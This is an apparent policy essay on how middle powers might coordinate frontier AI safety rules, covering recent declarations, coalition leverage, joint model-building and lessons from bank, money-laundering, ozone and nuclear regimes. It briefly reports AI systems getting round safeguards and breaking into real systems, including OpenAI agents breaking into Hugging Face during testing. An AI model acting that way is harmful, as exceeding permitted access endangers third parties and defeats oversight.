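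Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The Finnish press release counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, referred to 22 countries. Counting Finland twice gives 21 countries, and also counting the Commission as a country gives 22. The higher figures therefore do not show that anyone joined after the launch, though the call remains open.

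| Region | Countries that signed at launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Gulf | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates |
| Rest of Asia, with Türkiye | Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye |
| North America and Oceania | Canada, Australia |

More than half of these countries are European and none is Latin American. Together they have about 490 million people, roughly a third of India's population, but produce about a seventh of the world's economic output. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria were not among them, and neither were Britain, France and Japan.

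### A smaller group, with companies

On 9 November France launched a follow-up, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Only six states signed it that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed in September. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

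The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. They also committed to independent evaluation and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text is too weak. CeSIA has a point, because a promise to obey national standards does little where those standards aren't binding, and few countries outside the EU have binding ones for frontier models. The two official versions also differ on verification, which Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes among the urgent tasks and the Canadian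 version leaves out.

### Carney's proposals and Britain's G20 year

Mark Carney signed both texts. Canada's AI strategy describes AI as "a game of scale" dominated by "hegemons and hyperscalers" (great powers and giant cloud companies) and proposes that a "coalition of aligned democracies" pool resources, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). A coalition of democracies would exclude Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies.

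Carney's answer to such mismatches is "variable geometry", a different coalition for each issue. *Carney’s Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, calls this "improvisation in a nice suit" unless some rules apply to every coalition, such as honest procurement and security standards for critical infrastructure. Without such rules, a company could meet one coalition's standard and ignore another's.

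Carney has also proposed an international body for technology stability. The obvious model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. It coordinates non-binding financial standards among about two dozen economies, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, but not Nigeria. A similar body for AI would therefore include both leading countries, and it could not punish members that ignored its standards.

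Britain was on neither list of signatories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency instead. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported.

The G20 would fill many of the gaps in the September list because its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. Nigeria is represented only through the African Union. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), drawing on a report in Politico, described American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. If only willing countries sign, Britain may end up with something close to the September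 call.

Chatham House, a London research institute, has encouraged both approaches. In October, its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needed the support of the United States and China. Britain could do both if the middle powers first agreed on routine details, such as what counts as an incident, and then brought a finished draft to the G20. Britain has started with Norway, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers compute, defence, AI security and international governance.

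Chatham House's earlier paper *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) was more pessimistic, arguing in March that the political economy of AI makes coordination close to impossible and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. The September call partly supports this. Its signatories cited recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards and breaking into real systems, so the summer's incidents seem to have helped bring 20 countries together, but they were not enough to make those countries accept binding commitments.

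### What middle powers have to bargain with

After the second International AI Safety Report, some specialists met in Ottawa and suggested that middle powers create a new authority over AI companies. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quoted one speaker who doubted Canada could do much alone and said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. A coalition would have more leverage, though some of that leverage is less useful than it looks.

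Chipmaking equipment is the most dramatic example. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the best ones. If the Netherlands stopped supplying machines and spare parts, advanced chip production would suffer everywhere, including for the coalition's own companies. The United States could respond by stopping ASML's production, because the light sources for those machines come from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. The Netherlands could plausibly threaten to stop supplies to deter the United States from cutting off models or chips, but the same threat over a missed safety test would be much less plausible.

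Talent is harder to use as leverage. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a policy memo on what mid-sized economies could build together, notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure would include a Canadian-born researcher working in San Francisco, who gives Canada no bargaining power unless it can offer a job good enough to bring them home.

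Several members have spare energy that could power data centres, including Norway, Iceland and Canada, which have abundant low-carbon power, and the Gulf states, which have gas. A government that hosts a data centre could require safety tests from the developer that uses it. The government has little influence before construction, because the developer can still choose another country. It has much more once the data centre is built and can't be moved, but using that influence would deter future investors.

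Governments can also refuse to buy untested models for their ministries, hospitals and armed forces. They can often do this without passing a new law or upsetting many voters. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) lists coordinated demand as one of the strategies open to middle powers. Each government's order may be small for a frontier developer, but twenty governments that required the same test in their contracts would together be an important customer.

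Another option is to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as one of four strategies. It takes time. The Bennett School reports, for example, that Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1 percent to 8 percent in ten years.

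### Shutting out untested models

The coalition's best asset is probably its control over companies' access to its customers. Together with the rest of the EU, the September countries produce close to a quarter of the world's output. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

If the coalition banned the sale of any frontier model to its residents until a recognised institute had tested it, a developer could release the model elsewhere first. Companies in member countries would have to wait while their foreign competitors used the model, and a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a hospital in Oslo. The ban would also not cover accidents before release, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

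A stricter law would bar a company from selling any of its models to coalition members for a year if it released an untested one anywhere. Suppose a developer earns $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week, and each new model raises its revenue by 10 percent. A four-week delay for testing would cost it $400 million per model, or $1.6 billion a year if it releases four. How much it would expect to lose by disobeying depends on the coalition's share of its sales and on whether it believes the coalition would enforce the ban.

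| Coalition's share of revenue | Loss from a year's exclusion | How likely exclusion must seem for the developer to obey |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $10.4 billion | 15 percent |
| 10 percent | $5.2 billion | 31 percent |
| 5 percent | $2.6 billion | 62 percent |

A large coalition can therefore influence a developer even if the developer thinks the coalition will probably back down, but a small coalition has to convince the developer that it will carry out its threat. If the coalition accounts for less than about 3 percent of the developer's revenue, even being certain of exclusion would cost the developer less than the delays. The example leaves out competition, which could make compliance more expensive, because a Chinese developer with few customers in the coalition could ignore the law and release its models weeks earlier than its rivals.

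If the coalition carried out its threat, much of the harm would fall on its own companies. They would lose little if a single developer refused to comply, because they could switch to another. But the US government might tell all American developers to refuse, much as it asked them for a time not to share new models with Britain's testing institute. Customers would then have to rely on Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere and open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind, which makes the threat more believable, but they would have to pass the tests too. If one failed, the coalition could not stop people from downloading it and could only forbid cloud companies on its territory to run it.

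The burden would also be uneven. Ireland, which signed the call, hosts the European headquarters of Google and Meta, so it would risk jobs and tax revenue that Kenya would not. Countries outside the coalition would get models that had been tested, without risking anything.

Companies and governments have reacted to such pressure in different ways. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Canada tried to tax large technology companies, but dropped the tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Italy's demands were easy for OpenAI to meet and involved no dispute with the US government.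 A rule that delayed every American frontier model would be more like Canada's tax.

To avoid Canada's fate, a coalition could write the penalty into law beforehand, so that no minister has to choose to impose it during a trade dispute. Members could also agree to share the cost if the United States punished one of them, since twenty countries are harder to punish together than one at a time. The coalition also needs institutes that can finish a test in four weeks. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU already belong to the international testing network, but Britain, which coordinates it, did not join them in the September call. Starting with government procurement would let members practise on a rule that places little burden on them.

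### Building models together

A coalition with its own frontier models would have less need to threaten anyone. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single international laboratory that would develop the most advanced AI while governments banned such work everywhere else. That plan required the United States and China to give up their own projects, but more recent proposals do not.

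The *Blueprint* memo calls countries that might build models together "AI bridge powers". It concludes that existing, planned and achievable compute in Europe and elsewhere is likely to be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the memo, suggests starting with a few countries that contribute different things. Sweden might provide electricity and researchers, while others provide chips or specialised data. The members would share the costs and decisions, and all would be guaranteed access to the results. In June, Europe lost access to Claude Mythos 5 ten days after getting it, which shows why that guarantee matters.

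No single European site can supply the power for a frontier training run, so the partners would have to train one model in several places. Chips normally exchange results after every step of training, which works only if they are close together. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy for many steps and then sends the others a summary of what changed. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has shown that the most promising of these methods works at the scale of the largest models. The arrangement would also put copies of the weights in several countries, making them easier to steal.

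The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a "CERN for AI", named after Europe's shared physics laboratory, would cost roughly €30 to €35 billion over its first three years. The September countries could afford this, as the annual cost would be less than 0.1 percent of their combined output. But American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, about 25 times the proposed laboratory's annual budget. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre that year at $50 to $60 billion, which is more than the proposed laboratory's entire three-year budget.

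Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030. The partnership would also have to buy its chips from Nvidia or another company subject to American export law, so the US government could stop it from building new models. It would still own the models it had already built and could keep using them whatever the US government did, which is a real advantage over renting access.

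The potential partners also have divided loyalties. Several of the September countries, including Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had joined the American-led Pax Silica. GovCon Exec reported that when Norway signed, the American official in charge praised its critical minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world. A joint laboratory would need that kind of money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers fall back on groups led by Washington when they lack a framework of their own. It cites France's initial opposition to the EU joining Pax Silica as evidence that Europe is fragmented.

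*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, instead recommends that Britain and Canada combine their resources to put AI to use safely and at scale. This would be cheaper than training frontier models and would make both countries better-informed customers, but it would not protect them from another cut-off.

A joint laboratory might also make AI more dangerous by adding another competitor to the race. Its supporters reply that a public partnership would face less commercial pressure and could put more weight on trustworthiness. Ben Harack, another contributor to the memo, told the University of Oxford that middle powers acting together could be a strong third voice between the United States and China. But Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Its members would have spent tens of billions to avoid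 falling behind and would be under pressure to show results. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to pause, they would need the consent of a third developer that answered to a dozen governments.

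## How rules written by a few countries have spread to others

The usual compromise between a small group and a broad coalition is to let a few governments begin and others join later. The G7 intended this for its 2023 AI code of conduct. In bank regulation, money laundering, ozone protection and nuclear trade, a few countries wrote rules that many others later followed, but those others had different reasons for following and got different things in return.

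### Bank capital

In 1974, the German bank Herstatt failed, leaving banks abroad unpaid. In response, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich economies, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision that year. The committee's first standard, Basel I (1988), required international banks to hold capital, meaning money that can absorb losses, worth at least 8 percent of their assets after adjusting for risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted as half and needed $4. Basel II (2004) let large banks estimate risks with their own models, and Basel III raised the requirements after the 2008 financial crisis.

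The Basel Committee's members agree informally to write its standards into national law, and countries outside it have no obligation to adopt them. Yet by the late 1990s, more than a hundred of those outside countries had based their banking rules on Basel I, according to *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019).

The spread of Basel II and III is harder to explain, because the Committee wrote them for huge international banks and nobody campaigned for poor countries to adopt them. Yet a 2015 survey described in VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018) found that 90 of 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee had adopted at least part of Basel II or were doing so. Jones and Zeitz used a stricter measure and counted 71 that had adopted at least one of Basel II's ten components; the average was 3.5. Adoption was lower still in the poorer countries.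 The Global Economic Governance Programme's *What are Basel standards and why do they matter?* reports that 19 of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries used none of the 22 newer components and only five used ten or more.

Emily Jones, who leads Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, studied eleven developing countries and regions with a team of researchers. In *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, Jones (2020) attributes adoption of the Basel banking standards largely to reputation and competition. Politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya wanted to attract investors and build financial centres. Large Nigerian banks pushed for the standards at home so that foreign regulators would let them expand. Vietnamese regulators wanted a common language for supervising foreign banks. According to the programme's *Key findings*, the World Bank, the IMF and global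 banks applied less direct pressure than scholars had assumed, although IMF and World Bank advisers did recommend the standards in some cases.

Jones and Zeitz also tested these explanations statistically. In 2008, for each additional component that a regulator's peers in regional networks had adopted on average, the regulator had adopted about 1.1 more. For each additional component adopted in the countries where its banks operated, it had adopted about 0.6 more. Among the smaller group of countries still outside the Committee in 2013, only competition for investment had a statistically significant relationship with adoption. The results support the claim that foreign connections matter, but they do not show which ones do.

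They also measure rules on paper. Jones and Zeitz acknowledge that regulators can adopt a standard without enforcing it, which scholars call "mock compliance".

Countries outside the Basel Committee received no money and had no vote, but they could choose which rules to adopt. Kenya adopted the simple version of Basel II and left out the parts that rely on banks' own models. Ethiopia, whose government wanted control over lending and whose banks had few foreign ties, adopted none of the rules. The Committee admitted large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia only in 2009, after the financial crisis that started in the United States. They were present for the Basel III negotiations, but it is unclear how much influence they had.

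The countries that write the rules have not always applied them on time. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that by September 2025 only about a third of Basel Committee members had fully implemented the final version of Basel III, and that India and Türkiye had none of the revised rules in full effect. More members, around 80 percent, had adopted the main rules on credit and operational risk, according to the Basel Committee (2025). The United States helped to agree the final version in 2017, but its regulators were still proposing how to apply it in March 2026 (Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026)).

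### Money laundering

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from hiding money in the banking system. Its recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Teams of assessors check a country's laws and whether they work.

Unlike the Basel Committee, the FATF publishes lists of countries that fall short of its standards. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix specific weaknesses by set dates while the FATF monitors them more closely (FATF (2026)). The worst cases go on the "blacklist", and the FATF asks governments to require extra checks or impose countermeasures in response. North Korea and Iran have been on the blacklist for years.

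The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that private banks do most of the enforcing. A bank in London that handles dollar payments for a bank in a listed country faces more checks and more legal risk, so it may drop the business. According to UCLA's summary of Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, as foreign banks pull back, banks in the listed country press their own government for new laws, which leads to "deep and significant" improvements in compliance. Morse expects this to work only if investors trust the assessor and the country competes for capital.

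Other research gives the argument mixed support. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, two IMF economists, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. But *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, an unfinished conference paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), reports results that cast doubt on the market explanation.

There is less doubt that governments respond. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Indonesia and Nigeria, and by October 2006 it had removed them all. Listing may not have caused every reform, since a country on today's grey list has already promised changes and might have made some of them anyway. If Morse is wrong about the banks, the pressure presumably comes from other governments or from embarrassment.

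All 23 were outside the FATF, so its members were judging countries that had not written the rules. The terms have become fairer since then. Regional bodies now bring more than 200 jurisdictions and observers into the network, and the FATF has also listed its own members, though never a G7 country. It put South Africa, which is a member, on the grey list in February 2023 along with Nigeria, and removed both in October 2025 (FATF (2025)). Indonesia, first listed in 2001, became a member in 2023.

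### The ozone layer

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol sprays that were destroying the ozone layer. Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs at the time, so the countries writing the rules imposed the first cuts on themselves.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from these countries, and from 1993 members could not sell CFCs to them or import refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits.

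The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year ten extra years to comply. India and China still refused to join. Both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators, and the grace period delayed the cost of switching to other chemicals but didn't cover it. The protocol's trade restrictions were also a weaker threat to them than to most countries, because both could make CFCs themselves and had huge home markets. If they had used CFCs in all those refrigerators, they could eventually have cancelled out much of the members' cuts.

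In London in June 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It would have $160 million for the first three years, or $240 million if India and China joined. The additional $80 million came to about four cents per person in the two countries. Seven developing and seven developed countries would run the fund, and decisions would need a majority in each group. The members also amended the treaty to acknowledge that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

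The timing is good evidence that the fund mattered, but chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A country that built its refrigerator industry around them in 1990 risked being left with obsolete factories. For South Korea, which exported cars and appliances and joined in 1992, trade restrictions probably mattered more than money.

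By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally covered, and the fund has paid out more than $4 billion.

### Nuclear exports

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The following year seven suppliers began to meet privately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to promise not to use the goods for explosives and to accept international inspections. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as it became known, began requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

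Buyers could hardly avoid the conditions because nearly every country that could sell a reactor applied them. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, so a buyer refused by one could not simply turn to the other. Buyers that complied could keep importing nuclear technology, but they received no money and had no vote on the conditions. Developing countries complained that the suppliers were breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology.

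India had not signed that treaty, which it considered discriminatory because it allowed only five countries to keep nuclear weapons. Because it was cut off, India had to build most of its reactors itself, and a shortage of uranium later forced it to run them well below capacity. India still did not accept the suppliers' terms, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons again.

In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing and promised to follow the group's export guidelines. It kept its weapons and remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

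The exemption shows that a supplier group can change its terms for a country that is valuable enough. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. Pakistan, which had also tested weapons in 1998 but had a smaller market and less support in Washington, received no exemption. India still has no vote on changes to the guidelines it has promised to follow, though the group consults it about them. India applied for membership in 2016, but China opposed the application, and the group admits members only by consensus.

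### Speed and fairness

| Regime | What pushed outsiders to follow | What they received | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Reputation and competition | Freedom to choose which rules to copy | Over 100 countries within about ten years |
| Money laundering | Public lists, and perhaps banks' reactions to them | A way off the list; later, some seats | All 23 countries first listed were off within about six years |
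| Ozone | Trade restrictions | Money, extra time and half the votes on the fund | India and China joined within five years; universal by 2009 |
| Nuclear exports | Suppliers' refusal to sell | Access to technology | India held out for 34 years, then won an exemption |

Rules spread quickly when outsiders needed something that the rule-writers, or companies based in their countries, could withhold. It also helped if complying was easy. A regulator could copy just the easy parts of Basel II, but India would have had to give up its nuclear weapons to meet the nuclear suppliers' terms in full.

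India refused both the ozone treaty and the nuclear suppliers' terms. It joined the ozone treaty within two years of the London agreement, but the nuclear suppliers had to change their own rule to bring it partly in. With funding, India could replace its refrigerants, but no fund would have persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons. The ozone terms were therefore easier to accept, as well as more generous.

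Rules did not need fair terms to spread quickly. Basel I spread widely although outsiders had no part in writing it. The ozone treaty came closest to terms that outsiders accepted as fair. The countries that had caused most of the damage cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals first, and they gave the others more time, money through a shared fund, and equal power over how to spend it. The treaty also changed what factories made, whereas much of the adoption of Basel II may not have changed what banks do. Part of the treaty's success must be due to the availability of substitute chemicals, but the fund paid for factories to convert to them.

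These four cases make the compromise look more reliable than it is, because all four sets of rules spread. A group of mostly rich countries negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement and hoped that its rules on copied goods would become a wider standard, but the rules did not spread. Large developing countries criticised the agreement, the European Parliament rejected it in 2012, and only Japan has ratified it.

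### The G7's Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima AI Process, named after the city that hosted the 2023 G7 summit, is the clearest attempt to spread AI rules in this way. It produced the code of conduct that the G7 published two days before the Bletchley summit. In the code, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to test their systems for risks, deal with incidents after release and publish information about what the systems can and cannot do.

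Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for supportive governments in May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, 2024) and had grown to 57 countries and one region by October 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community*, 2025). The ministry's August 2026 list has 69 countries and the EU. It includes the United States, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, but not China or Brazil.

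The code is spreading quickly by number of countries, but joining the group requires very little. The group's 2026 action plan describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries "supporting the spirit" of the process (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026)). Members exchange information but do not have to make their developers follow the code. At least six members, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, have also signed the agreement for China's rival organisation.

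Company reports are a better measure of the code's effect. In December 2024 the G7 finished a reporting framework in which developers describe how they apply the code. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, publishes the answers. The first 20 reports appeared on 22 April 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). A shorter form followed in 2026 to make it easier for smaller firms to take part. The process also has a community of about 55 partner organisations, ranging from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to a preparatory school. It does not include Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

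The code has spread more like Basel II than like the ozone treaty, though countries have even less incentive to take it up. Following Basel rules may make it easier for a bank to open a branch abroad, while a government in the Friends Group gets invitations to meetings, the next of which is in Tokyo in February 2027.

India is still dissatisfied despite its membership. At the June 2025 event that Digital Watch recorded, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry said the real power of AI was still concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. He wanted countries of the Global South to take part in making decisions and to have access to computing power and more inclusive data.

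### Certifying countries

A stronger version would attach consequences to the rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. They based it on the FATF and on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to the same three bodies, whose checks are more intrusive than self-reporting.

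To obtain a certificate, a country would need to adopt minimum standards in law and show that it could enforce them. In Trager and colleagues' version, the country's regulator would license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The organisation would check the national regulator, which would check the companies. This should make the plan more acceptable to countries with leading developers, because foreign inspectors would not learn how those developers' models work.

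Certified countries would then restrict trade with uncertified ones. Suppose a company in an uncertified country trained a model and a firm in Brazil used it to build hospital software. Certified countries would refuse to import the software, even if Brazil had a certificate. They could also stop selling advanced chips to the uncertified country.

In aviation, for example, the US regulator assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of those that do not. Countries that fall short can also get help. After an international audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States went there to provide training.

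Trager and colleagues add the option of making enforcement a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing outsiders to others, but under this rule a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. The rule could also make the whole system fragile, and Trager and colleagues accept that if one key market left, a cascade of others might follow.

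The proposal offers outsiders more than the Basel Committee did. The organisation's board would include countries with and without frontier AI. It could follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A poorer country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead of paying for its own technical regulator. The plan could start with a few governments, while all UN members contributed to its design.

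### Which conditions hold for AI

Trager and colleagues assumed that countries with advanced AI would first regulate it at home. The United States has no mandatory federal licensing of models, so it would not qualify under the proposed standards, and certified countries would have to exclude most of the world's best models. As the largest producer, the United States would probably oppose the scheme, whereas the largest users of ozone-depleting chemicals agreed to cut first.

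Rival suppliers are another obstacle. The nuclear guidelines worked partly because the Soviet Union applied them too. China has less reason to help the United States withhold AI, because it gains the customers that American suppliers turn away. An uncertified country can also download a Chinese open-weight model that is nearly as good as the American models it was refused.

The import ban would be hard to enforce in any case. Customs officers could check a refrigerator for CFCs. The ozone treaty's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Much of the trade that Trager and colleagues want to restrict is likewise in goods that are made with AI but don't contain it. If an engineer uses an uncertified model to design a car part, customs officers can't tell by inspecting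 the part. A ban on selling the model itself as an online service would be much easier to enforce.

AI also has no settled standard to certify against. The Basel Committee could require banks to hold 8 percent capital, and parties to the ozone treaty could count tonnes of CFCs. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and noted that the figure would need adjusting. When they published, training GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times that many, by outside estimates. Governments could agree on a computing threshold, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and they do not yet agree on which test results should stop a release.

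AI has nothing like the ozone fund, although the UN Secretary-General has asked for one. Free monitoring would make it cheaper for a poor country to obey the rules, but it would not provide the chips or models that India and many other countries say they want. Trager and colleagues want an organisation to share safe AI and its benefits widely, but they do not set out a budget for it.

Chips meet the conditions better than models do. Only a few countries supply the best ones, buyers have no equally good substitute, and it is easier to count chips in a data centre than to trace a model's influence on a product. A certificate could also be better for chip buyers than an American licence. Nigeria would know which security rules it had to adopt, could ask for help in meeting them, and would have a seat on the body that judged it, or at least a vote on who sat there. The United States would have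 to give up its freedom to change the conditions at will, which it has refused to do even for its allies.

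## How far a large digital market gives bargaining power

Countries that buy their chips and models abroad have little to offer the United States in exchange for fairer terms except access to their customers. Four such countries, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, together have about 1.5 billion people online, more than three times the population of the European Union.

A government can turn those users into influence only if a company values them, for what they pay now, what they might pay later or the data they provide. As with a coalition's ban, the company must also believe the threat of exclusion and expect to lose less by complying than by being excluded. Even then, the government has changed what the company does in only one country. To shape international terms, either the company must find it easier to follow the same rule everywhere, or other governments must want this government's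 agreement enough to change their text. India managed the second in the ozone talks, where members created a fund partly to bring it in. But those members feared what India's factories might emit, and India has no comparable power to do damage with frontier AI.

### Many users, little revenue

| Country | People online (approximate) | Income per person (approximate) | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
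| India | 1 billion | $2,800 | About 38,000 subsidised AI chips in early 2026 |
| Indonesia | 230 million | $5,000 | Mostly private projects, such as a $200 million centre that Indosat and Nvidia announced in 2024 |
| Brazil | 185 million | $10,000 | A 2024 plan for 23 billion reais of AI spending over four years, including a supercomputer |
| Nigeria | 110 million | $1,200 | Little so far; the African company Cassava plans to install Nvidia chips there after South Africa |

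Indians downloaded generative AI apps 600 million times in 2025, 16 percent of the world total, but accounted for less than 1 percent of spending inside such apps, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). PoweredByAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*, a repost of a February 2026 TechCrunch article, put the shares at roughly 20 percent of downloads and 1 percent of spending. India accounts for 13.7 percent of ChatGPT app installations since the app's launch and the United States for 10.3 percent, but Americans supplied over 38 percent of its revenue (DT Next's *ChatGPT beats all competitors in revenue generation from users*).

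The companies created part of this gap deliberately. OpenAI gave Indians free access to a paid plan, and Perplexity did the same through the phone company Airtel, though both offers had ended by February. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* explains that such companies wanted to build a large user base before their rivals did, and to collect data they could later make money from.

The other large digital markets may be worth more per user than India's. PoweredByAI's *India's app market is booming* reports that apps of all kinds earn about 3 cents per download in India and more than 20 cents in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The Indian figure may be slightly low, since the totals for the first quarter of 2026 in Shivam (2026), *India leads mobile app downloads, usage, but spending gap persists*, work out at about 5 cents. If Indonesia and Brazil match their regions' earnings per download,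 and users in all three countries download the same number of apps, Indonesia and Brazil are each worth about as much to app companies as India, with less than a quarter of its users. Nigeria, which is poorer than India, is probably worth much less than any of the three.

App spending leaves out most sales to businesses. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that under 20 percent of its 2025 revenue came from subscriptions, while about 47 percent came through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its annualised revenue in India had doubled in four months (LexisNexis' *Anthropic's revenue run-rate doubled in India in 4 months, says CEO Amodei*). The company calls India its largest market after the United States, probably measured by use. Even if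 it means by revenue, all countries outside the United States together supplied only about a third of its 2025 revenue.

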